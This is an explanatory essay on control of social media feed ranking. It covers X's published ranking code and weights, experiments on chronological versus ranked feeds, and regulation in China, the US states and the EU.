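# Who should control information filtering: companies, the state or users, and the case for many filters

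## What is an information filter, and who can control it?

An information filter is any rule or program that selects, ranks, labels or hides items before a person sees them. Examples include social media feeds, search results, spam folders, newspaper front pages, and an AI assistant that reads twenty web pages and returns one paragraph. Most of the argument over control concerns recommender systems. These systems pick items for a person who often has not typed any query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2022). Algorithms also largely determine who will hear a person who posts online, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

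Filtering is much older than computers. In *Information Filtering* (1998), the computer scientist Jacob Palme counted publishers, editors, schools and political organisations among the filters of earlier societies. He used the word "censorship" only for control that serves a government's needs, and thought most filtering in democracies served readers. But he also noted that politicians, the establishment and scientists had all steered the flow of information for their own purposes.

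### Why filtering is unavoidable

Palme's case for filters starts from the time it takes to write and read messages. A simple message takes about four minutes to write and half a minute to read, so when it goes to more than eight people, they spend more time on it in total than the writer did. A thousand recipients together spend more than eight hours reading a message that still took only four minutes to write. Senders have little reason to limit what they send, and recipients have to do the sorting.

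Columbia Journalism School's *Algorithms*, a lecture on filter design, roughly estimates how much sorting that is. It assumes that a reader opens about ten items a day, and that between a thousand and a hundred thousand publishers publish in English, each producing between ten and a thousand items daily. That gives between ten thousand and a hundred million new items a day. The lecturer discards the bottom of that range because the Associated Press alone distributes about ten thousand stories a day. The reader therefore sees between one item in ten thousand and one in ten million. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and including social media posts and items in other languages would make the fraction smaller still. Picking at random would not help, because ten items out of ten million would miss nearly every subject.

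People can choose between filters but cannot go without one. Even the chronological feed, which people often describe as unfiltered, is a filter. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting what will interest the reader. This rule favors some accounts over others, since whoever posts most often gets to be the loudest, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) observe in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*.

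### How a modern feed picks its posts

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because the company has published much of its code, in several releases since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version from the finished timeline back to its inputs. Details differ between platforms and between releases, but the general sequence of steps is common.

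In the 2025 code, the program first collects about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the feed. Some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user does not follow. About 35 separate sources supply the second group. A post outside this pool cannot appear, however well it would have scored.

Next, a model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The 2025 version estimates 15 probabilities per post, such as the chance of a like, a reply or a repost. An older technique, collaborative filtering, shows how such predictions are possible. It uses a mostly blank table with a row for every user and a column for every item. To fill in a blank, the program finds people whose past reactions resemble this user's and looks at how they reacted to the item. Columbia Journalism School explains that the method worked for Amazon's hairbrushes and batteries as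 well as for books because it needs no information about what an item contains. Current models use far more data. The 2023 version of X's ranker took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past behaviour.

Most of the predicted responses are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms have huge amounts of this data. They can also survey users directly, as Facebook has done by asking whether individual posts were "worth their time". Only a tiny fraction of users ever answer such a survey, but Stray and colleagues describe how a platform can train a model on those answers to predict what everyone else would have said.

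The program then has to turn many predictions into one ranking. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight that the platform gives it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform about what each response is worth. The weights largely determine the filter's objective, the quantity its builders want it to maximise. Platforms can change the weights, so any quoted weight needs a date. X gave a reply a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in August 2026. It gave a like 0.5 in both years, but 0.708 by December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user called Mick.

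*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August 2026 code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. A claim that circulated that month, that one user's report cancels 468 likes, was therefore mistaken. The weight on reports was 468 times the weight on likes, but reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the score at all.

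The code then adjusts the summed score. With the default values in the 2025 code, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and a reply keeps 75% of what is left, so a reply from such an account keeps 56.25%. The August 2026 code also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%.

Moderation rules apply at several points. Moderation means removing, hiding or labelling items that break a rule, while curation means choosing and ordering items. In the August 2026 code, a separate set of visibility rules can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it. These rules apply 26 more checks to a stranger's post than to one from an account the viewer follows. The program selects 50 posts and shows 35, so that late removals don't leave gaps. Finally, it adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts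 to follow.

The line between moderation and curation is not always clean. Mick quotes X's own description of a label for posts that fish for replies: the ranking does not count predicted replies to a post that carries it. Attaching the label is an act of moderation, but its effect is on the order of the feed. (One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that X had turned this on.)

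### Two posts and two orders

An example shows how much depends on the weighted sum. Suppose the model has made three predictions about each of two posts that one user could see.

| | Click | Reply | Would say "worth my time" | Click + 5 × reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a report on a council meeting | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Post B, an insult | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Suppose the platform scores a post by its click probability plus five times its reply probability. Post A scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20 and Post B scores 0.20 + 5 × 0.15 = 0.95, so Post B ranks first. If the platform ranks by "worth my time" instead, Post A leads by 0.70 to 0.20. The order reverses only because the objective changed. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the predictions could be perfectly accurate.

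Post B is ahead on both clicks and replies, so it ranks first under any positive weights on those two responses. At X's 2023 reply weight of 13.5, for example, Post A would score 0.37 and Post B about 2.23. Post A can rank first only if the formula includes another response. If the platform adds "worth my time" with weight w to the original formula, Post A scores 0.20 + 0.70w and Post B scores 0.95 + 0.20w, so Post A ranks first when w is greater than 1.5. Whoever chooses which responses the model predicts therefore has as much control over the ranking as whoever sets the weights.

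Neither ranking in the example is neutral. The click-and-reply score counts a furious retort and a careful answer the same way. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. The "worth my time" score measures what a person would tell a survey, and Stray and colleagues warn that answers shift with the wording of the question and with the wish to look good. Some people will call the council report worthwhile because that is the respectable answer. Neither score measures Post B's effect on the person it insults.

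Clicks, replies and survey answers are all proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people or society value, and any proxy can differ from what it stands for. Using a proxy can make it less accurate, much as teachers begin teaching to the test once test scores decide who advances. DiResta and Kramer make the general point that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place."

### Which decisions can someone control?

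The weights are not the only way to change the order of the two posts. A rule against insults would remove Post B at any score. A chronological feed would put whichever post is newer on top. "Who controls the feed?" is really a question about at least five decisions, and different parties can hold them:

1. Eligibility: which items may appear at all.
2. The objective: what the ranking tries to maximise.
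3. The default: which filter a person gets without choosing one.
4. The alternatives: which other filters a person can switch to.
5. The data: who can see what people read and how the filter treated it.

Companies write most, but not all, eligibility rules. X's August 2026 code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment above it quotes the relevant statute. Users also affect eligibility by muting and blocking, and on X, following an author exempts that author's posts from the 26 extra checks.

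The company usually controls the objective. Users have some influence when they tap "not interested", and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted in 2023 that Twitter gave a high weight to the predicted chance of such feedback. But the tap changes only the model's predictions about that user, not the weights. Users have more control on MySky, a feed on Bluesky, a social network whose underlying technology lets outsiders run feeds. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026. They set sliders for how far the ranking should favour posts they are likely to engage with and posts that are constructive, and they divide the feed between sources such as followed accounts and popular posts. MySky's makers still decide which sliders exist and how to measure "constructive". Governments can influence an objective without setting it. The European Union's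 Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks.

The default matters because it applies to everyone who never opens the settings. On X, the default is "For You", the feed that appears when a user opens the app, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A user who switches to another feed changes only what they see themselves, while a company or a law can change the default for everyone.

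Having alternatives is separate from having a good default. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user. The state guarantees that an alternative exists, the company designs it, and the user decides whether to switch. Alternatives can also come from middleware, which is third-party software that sits between a platform and its users and curates or moderates as each user chooses. Nieman Lab's *Are we stuck in filter bubbles?* was already calling for "an ecology of custom filters" in 2012. How much middleware can do depends partly on where it sits, since a filter that runs after the platform's own can only reorder or hide what the platform passes on.

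Outsiders are weakest on data because platforms hold the records of what people read. Palme warned in 1998 that a database of ratings could expose the tastes of everyone who contributed to it. Bekavac and Mayer found a current example of the problem in X's 2025 code, where a logging function, off by default, counts how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. Outsiders can get some of this knowledge. European law requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language and gives approved researchers access to non-public data. In August 2026, according to Slashdot, X announced a feature that lets users see whether its ranking systems have affected their account or posts.

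Publishing code also helps, but only with the parts that are published. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where X's live 2025 system depended on something missing from the release, including the working values of 30 ranking weights, all of which were set to zero in the public copy. X published working weights in August 2026, but only X can change them.

A single feed can thus have several controllers at once, and control over one decision may be of little use without control over another. If a user could freely set the weights in the example above, but the company predicted only clicks and replies, the insult would still appear first under any combination of positive weights.

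## Should companies decide what people see?

On most large platforms, the company writes the eligibility rules, sets the objective, picks the default and keeps the data. The arguments for this arrangement are about competence and rights, while those against it are mostly about incentives and power. Researchers have tested some of the arguments against it in experiments on real feeds.

### The case for company control

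The simplest argument for letting companies filter information is that they are best placed to do it. People cannot search for an event they have not heard of, as Stray and colleagues note, so a news feed has to predict what will interest them. The platform already has the data for these predictions and the engineers and computers to make them at scale. An outsider would have to obtain the data or do without it.

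Filters also need constant repair, because spammers and publishers adapt to the current rules. For example, early recommenders ranked items by predicted clicks and so rewarded misleading headlines, according to *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021). Yahoo and Facebook responded by counting how long a reader stayed on a page before coming back. That measure was still crude, so Facebook and others trained models on examples people had labelled as clickbait. A company that runs the whole feed can give everyone such a fix at once. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also lowers the rank of sources that repeatedly share misinformation, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

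Central control also gives the public one place to complain. If a feed promotes a scam, a regulator knows which company to question. With hundreds of independent filters, it might be hard to tell which one caused the harm, and some of the operators would be hobbyists without the money to pay a fine.

Another argument for letting companies decide is the freedom to edit. A newspaper doesn't have to print every letter it receives, and a company may want to run a civil forum, or a silly one, and choose posts to suit it. American law gives that choice some constitutional protection. People who dislike the result can leave, and the company loses money if enough of them do.

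### The case against

Reisman (2021), in *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons*, agrees that people need filters but argues that platforms should not run them. His first objection is that platforms sell advertising, so they gain when people stay longer and click more, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards. Newspapers have long separated editorial decisions from advertising sales, and Reisman asks why nobody insists on the same for feeds.

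Stray and colleagues, who include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, point out that even on services funded by advertising, one system often picks the posts and another picks the advertisements. In many settings, better ranking of posts does not directly increase revenue. The incentive probably works more through total time and attention than through any single post. In October 2024, Meta told investors that its AI had increased time spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%, according to WebJosh's *AI-Driven Algorithm Increases Screen Time Of Facebook, Instagram Users*.

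Reisman's second complaint is more damaging because it weakens the reply that people can leave. A network is more useful to each member when more people use it, so someone who quits Facebook over its ranking also gives up the relatives, clubs and customers who stay. These network effects come from posting and reaching people. Reisman thinks filtering has almost none, since one person's filter can work well even if nobody else uses it. That is a little too strong, because collaborative filtering needs data about other people, though the platform could provide it. The company supplies the network and the filter together, so the fact that users stay is weak evidence that they like the filter.

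Outsiders also struggle to find out what the rules are. X left its working weights out of its 2025 code release. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) had to piece together a history of Facebook's rules from 399 policy announcements for *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*.

A study by Talaga and colleagues gives a sense of how much one company can change what people see. From 2021, Meta lowered the ranking of news and political posts. The researchers collected 5.2 million posts that 40 American news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025, and used the 7.9 billion reactions to them as a proxy for how many people saw them. Average reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, even though the organisations posted more in those years. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National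 Football League, rose by 78%, so a general loss of interest in Facebook does not explain the fall. Low-quality outlets lost the most. Meta ended the policy in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, and reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets.

This is an inference from timing and comparison groups, since Meta did not randomise the change, and the data stop only weeks after the reversal. But Talaga and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations and found that Facebook was not losing users, other platforms showed no similar decline, and visits to some of the same outlets' websites held fairly steady.

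### What ranking by engagement adds

To measure a ranking's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison for 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, and participants rated both sets in random order.

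The ranked timelines contained more anger and partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies appeared in 11.6% of ranked tweets and 8.5% of chronological ones. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. Participants also said that the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other political side, though the effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the ordinary spread between participants).

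Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these, scoring a "no" as −1 and a "yes" as 1. The ranked timeline averaged 0.53 over all tweets and the chronological one 0.51, but for political tweets the ranked timeline scored lower, at 0.47 against 0.52. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The gap between clicks and "worth my time" in the invented example of the council report and the insult therefore also exists in practice, at least for politics. Overall, people still preferred the ranked tweets, though only slightly, so these results don't show that engagement ranking gives people feeds they dislike.

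Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 151 times in the chronological timelines and 1,387 times in the ranked ones. No other account gained more than 144 appearances. Reuters fell from 532 appearances to 14, partly because a chronological feed favours organisations that post all day. Journalists alleged at the time that Twitter had installed code to boost Musk's posts, and Musk denied it. The counts cannot settle that dispute, because ordinary engagement ranking would also raise a very popular account, but Musk's gain was more than eight times the next largest.

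The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also reported their feelings tweet by tweet, so it is unclear whether a ranked feed has a lasting effect on people's opinions.

### Do ranked feeds change opinions?

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran a large test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. They recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. The recruits were heavy users. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79).

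On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed, but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%. Platformer attributes the increase to the chronological feed removing Meta's penalty for those who repeatedly share misinformation. On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1% and incivility did not fall.

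After three months, none of this had made a significant difference to participants' political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. In one, the researchers removed reshared posts, which left participants knowing less about the news but no less polarised. In the other, they cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

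*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives two reasons to be cautious about the studies. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to observe it, judged the work rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence. The experiment also changed the feeds of only scattered individuals, while their friends kept ranked feeds. Ranking therefore still affected what those friends saw and passed on, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if the whole platform changed.

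Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching X's ranking on as well as off. Switching off a ranking people already use shows whether its effects go away, but not whether it had effects in the first place. The researchers could test both directions because 24% of the people they recruited were using the chronological feed. Working without the company's cooperation, they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

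About 1,200 of those people had started on the chronological feed. Of those moved to the ranked feed, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed. The ranked group was also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% against 33.4%), and gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Among the roughly 3,760 people who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off changed none of these opinions significantly. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change, whichever feed people had started on.

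The researchers also captured the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting.

| Share of posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from whom people follow. Participants who were moved to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially activists' accounts. People keep seeing posts from the activists they follow after the ranking is turned off. Consistent with this, the chronological feeds of participants who had been moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of participants who had stayed on the chronological setting.

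The asymmetry may instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else, for instance in how much they want control. It remained after adjustments for age, education and other recorded traits, but these could not rule out the influence of unmeasured traits. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and X has changed its code several times since 2023. The results do not show that Musk intended the tilt, since an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

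In both the Facebook and X experiments, switching a ranking off did little to change opinions within two or three months. Only the X study tested switching one on. Affective polarisation did not change in either experiment, but it can respond to a more targeted intervention. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked X feeds to move posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down, and participants' feelings towards the other party shifted. So what a ranking pushes up may matter more than whether a feed has one.

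The chronological feed is also an awkward baseline, because it is itself a filter and each experiment compared one filter with another. It raised untrustworthy content on Facebook, more than doubled the share of news organisations on X, and still includes accounts that users followed because an earlier ranking suggested them. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s* concluded that chronological feeds may not improve social media. Taking ranking away from companies without substituting another ranking would therefore be a poor remedy.

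### Can companies choose better objectives themselves?

If the trouble is the objective, the easiest fix would be for the company to change it, and companies have often tried. In 2017 and 2018 Facebook added "meaningful social interactions" to several of its systems as a proxy for well-being. Twitter worked on measures of healthy conversation. According to Bengani, Stray and Thorburn's *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (2023), TikTok breaks up runs of videos about subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness, which may be harmless individually but not in clusters.

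In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues found that such changes follow a common routine. Staff notice a problem, collect labelled examples of it, train a model to detect it and adjust the ranking. This has worked for several problems, including clickbait. But it usually starts after a problem has spread, and it favours the problems staff happen to notice and the values they hold. A fix can also cause new problems. A company that replaces clicks with viewing time gets less clickbait but perhaps more compulsive use. When the paper came out, Facebook had published no evidence on whether ranking by "meaningful social interactions" had made anyone better off.

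Platforms could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each participant's twenty or so tweets by that person's stated preferences. Anger and partisan hostility fell, but most of the fall came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided the problem. The pool was small, and engagement ranking had already picked half of it, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better. Better objectives look technically possible, but someone still has to decide whether people who ask for a feed without their opponents should get one, and surveying those same people cannot answer that question.

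Companies have commercial reasons to make some of these improvements. Bengani and colleagues note that variety can keep users from leaving. But they also describe a case where the interests of platforms and the public may diverge. When Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations, the variety of what each listener streamed fell by 11.5%, even though variety across all listeners rose by almost 6%. A company that cares about total listening has little reason to reverse the fall in each listener's variety.

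In the 2020 experiment, participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram, and Iyer reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. A company could build a better alternative than a chronological feed, so these figures may overstate how much time it would lose. Even so, a company that gives up engagement on its own risks losing users to rivals that have not. Users' ability to leave counted in favour of company control, but they may leave a dull feed sooner than a divisive one.

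Built-in controls have a similar weakness. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, which do nothing, could still raise users' satisfaction, so a company can gain some goodwill without giving users any control.

A company can also withdraw a real improvement. Meta's demotion of news affected low-quality outlets most, as many critics of Facebook had wanted, though it also demoted good reporting. Meta then reversed the policy within weeks of an election, and the affected users had no vote on either decision.

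## Should the state decide what filters may do?

Users have no vote on how a company ranks their feeds, but in a democracy they can vote for their government. Governments have begun to regulate filters. Some tell platforms which content to promote or carry, while others restrict a method of ranking or make companies assess the risks of their own systems. Officials also sometimes ask a company for what they want instead of using the law.

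### Why involve the state?

The democratic argument for state control is that rules affecting what a whole country learns should come from people the country can vote out. This argument has limited force, because elections aren't decided by how much weight a feed gives to replies, and unelected officials write most of the detail. But a statute is at least public before it takes effect, and voters can punish the party that passed it.

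Filters also affect people who never chose them. The insult in the earlier example may hurt its target, who might not use the platform, and a misinformed voter helps choose everybody's government. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Because the harm falls on others, neither the company nor the reader has much reason to prevent it.

Competition can make this worse, because a company that gives up engagement on its own may lose users to its rivals, even if every company would accept a limit that applied to all. A law that binds all of them removes that risk.

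The argument with the most political support concerns children, who are less able to judge how a feed affects them. California's legislature cited figures that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one social media platform and that more than a third do so almost constantly. Bloomberg Law reported that at a 2025 hearing on the state's law, Judge Ryan Nelson compared the industry's position to that of tobacco companies and said addictive algorithms might be "actually worse than a carcinogen".

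### What could go wrong

A government that controls filters can use them to hide its own failures. Demoting a post works better for this than deleting it, because the author would notice a deletion but may never learn that the post reached only a tenth of its usual audience. Even if well-meaning officials write the law, whoever wins the next election inherits its powers. People who support a power to demote "harmful" political content could therefore see their opponents decide what counts as harmful.

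A statute can also impose the same mistake on every platform at once. When one company picks a bad objective, its rivals' users are unaffected, and researchers can compare the platforms. Correcting a mistake in a statute is also slow. X changed its weight on likes between August and December 2026, while California passed its law on minors' feeds in 2024 and is still defending it in court.

### Telling platforms what to promote: China

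China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go furthest in controlling what filters select. They require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values and to display content that fits those values prominently on home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 registered algorithms, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

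The same document contains rules that many Western campaigners would welcome. It forbids algorithms that cause addiction, protects delivery workers from unreasonable scheduling, and bans the use of personal data to charge some customers more than others. It also lets users switch off personalized recommendations.

Fines under the rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), a small sum for a large platform. Regulators rely more on campaigns and orders to correct a service. One campaign, from November 2024 to February 2025, told platforms to stop feeding users highly similar content and to prevent manipulation of trending lists. In September 2025 the regulator disciplined Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou, three large social media companies, because their trending lists gave too much space to celebrity gossip and other trivia.

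A regulator that can remove gossip from a trending list, as some people might prefer, can remove a protest in the same way, and the 2022 rules give it grounds to do both. Protection against misuse has to come from outside the rules, from courts, journalists and opposition parties, and in China these are weak or absent.

### Telling platforms what to carry: Texas and Florida

Two American states took the opposite approach in 2021, passing laws to limit what platforms could suppress after conservatives complained of censorship. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they express. Florida barred platforms from banning political candidates and from using algorithms to prioritise or hide posts by or about them.

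These laws put the state in charge of an editorial decision, though they might also look like a defence against censorship. If a platform demotes racist posts because it objects to racism, the Texas law treats that as viewpoint discrimination.

The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of the biggest platforms and had not worked out what else the laws might cover, such as direct messages or email sorting.

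A majority nevertheless gave the lower courts guidance. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression protected by the First Amendment when they remove, label or demote posts under their own content standards. The government may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views. The majority relied on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, a 1974 case that struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. The Court had thought that editors might respond to the law by printing less about politics.

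In a footnote, the *Moody* majority said it did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online, without regard to any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote about such feeds in a separate opinion, asking whether a company expresses anything when its algorithm just shows each user whatever that user will probably like. Much of the later litigation is about that question.

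### Restricting a way of ranking: California

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bars platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" unless a parent gives verified consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or prioritises users' posts using information about the user or the user's device. It does not restrict the content of posts. The main exceptions, listed in the federal trial judge's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), let a platform answer a minor's searches and show posts from creators the minor has asked to see. Platforms must let parents limit time on a personalised feed, with a default limit of one hour a day. From January 2027, platforms must also assess whether users are minors.

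The definition depends on the data a filter uses, not its objective. A feed that ranked posts by whether a particular teenager would call them "worth my time" would need parental consent. A feed that ranked posts by total clicks from everyone would not, even though it could still put the insult above the council report. According to MediaPost, Meta told the court that the law would push feeds towards whatever the majority likes and drown out smaller communities. This is a prediction from a party to the case, and a platform could use editors' picks instead, but popularity is an obvious substitute for personal data.

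NetChoice challenged the law first. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left most of it in place. Judge Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that an algorithm is more likely to count as speech the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not expressive". Courts therefore need to examine each feed separately. NetChoice had named six covered platforms but described how only three of them worked, and the law might also reach sites such as ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com.

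For now, California may restrict the ranking that decides which posts a teenager sees, but it may not stop platforms from showing minors how many likes a post has received. The court blocked that rule because it thought the rule restricted speech based on its content and that California could encourage voluntary filters instead.

Google, Meta and TikTok then sued individually, and Davila refused to block the feed rules on 5 August 2026. He distinguished moderation from personalisation. A ban on nudity or hate speech records people's view of what is bad, and the platform expresses that view by enforcing the ban. A personalised feed, he wrote, is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos to someone who watches them to the end, regardless of what its managers think of the videos.

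The companies replied that their employees decide what the algorithm should maximise. Davila accepted this but found no message in that decision, because the company leaves the algorithm to determine what each user sees. He also rejected the argument that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate.

The mirror comparison is misleading if it suggests that the company has no influence over the result. The insult and the council report changed places for the same user when the platform counted different responses. But the choice of objective can matter a great deal without being a message, and whether the First Amendment applies depends only on whether the choice is a message.

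If this legal test protects editorial direction, a platform whose owner promotes his own politics may be harder to regulate than one that ranks posts only to get clicks. Companies would then have a reason to build more of their own opinions into their feeds.

The ruling also does little to settle whether SB 976 will help children. Davila found that the companies were unlikely to show that any speech of their own was at stake, so California did not have to justify restricting it. In its October 2026 appeal brief, quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state argued that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an example that California's lawyers gave at a June hearing, in which a feed showed a girl a video of the "blackout challenge" and she afterwards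 passed out. That example shows how serious the harm can be, but not how often it happens or whether a feed based on popularity would have prevented it. The 2020 and 2023 feed experiments do not answer these questions either, because they studied adults.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in a brief with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation that teenagers have their own First Amendment rights and that the law keeps them from using tools that would bring them other people's speech. Mackey (2026) notes in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that the case had mostly been about the companies' rights. The argument about teenagers' rights would still matter if the companies' feeds turned out not to be speech, because the posts in them are speech.

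When the companies made a similar argument, Davila answered that minors can still search for anything the feed would have shown them. But a teenager may not know that a support group for her illness exists until a feed suggests it. The law does let her follow the group once she has found it. It also lets her parents restore the personalised feed, though that helps less if she wants to keep the subject from them.

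The companies' appeal is pending before the Ninth Circuit. On 21 August, Davila refused to suspend the feed rules in the meantime because he found that the companies had not shown irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). A group of law professors supports the companies, arguing that the First Amendment covers judgments about "whether individual messages fit together in a specific compilation", as MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports. Davila cautioned that his ruling was preliminary and that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

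California has meanwhile gone further with a newer law, AB 1709, which from January 2027 will bar platforms from offering under-16s features it deems "addictive", including infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. The three companies sued in November 2026. In its complaint, quoted by Lecher (2026) in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*, Meta accuses the state of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". The EFF had warned legislators that such a broad law would amount to banning teenagers from social media. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) responds in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the companies are mostly repeating arguments Davila rejected in August, in a case where EPIC supported the state.

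### Requiring risk assessments: the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how companies make decisions about filters. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their services create. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article puts the risks in four groups:

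- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires a company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The options listed include testing and adapting its recommender system and changing its interface or moderation. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

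Suppose an assessment finds that a feed pushes insults at election candidates. The company could lower the weight on replies, limit how far such posts spread among strangers, or add another predicted response to the formula. The Commission can reject a remedy as inadequate, but the law doesn't prescribe one. Different platforms can therefore try different remedies, and one company's poor choice doesn't have to become a rule for all of them. Annual assessments also allow quicker revision than a statute does.

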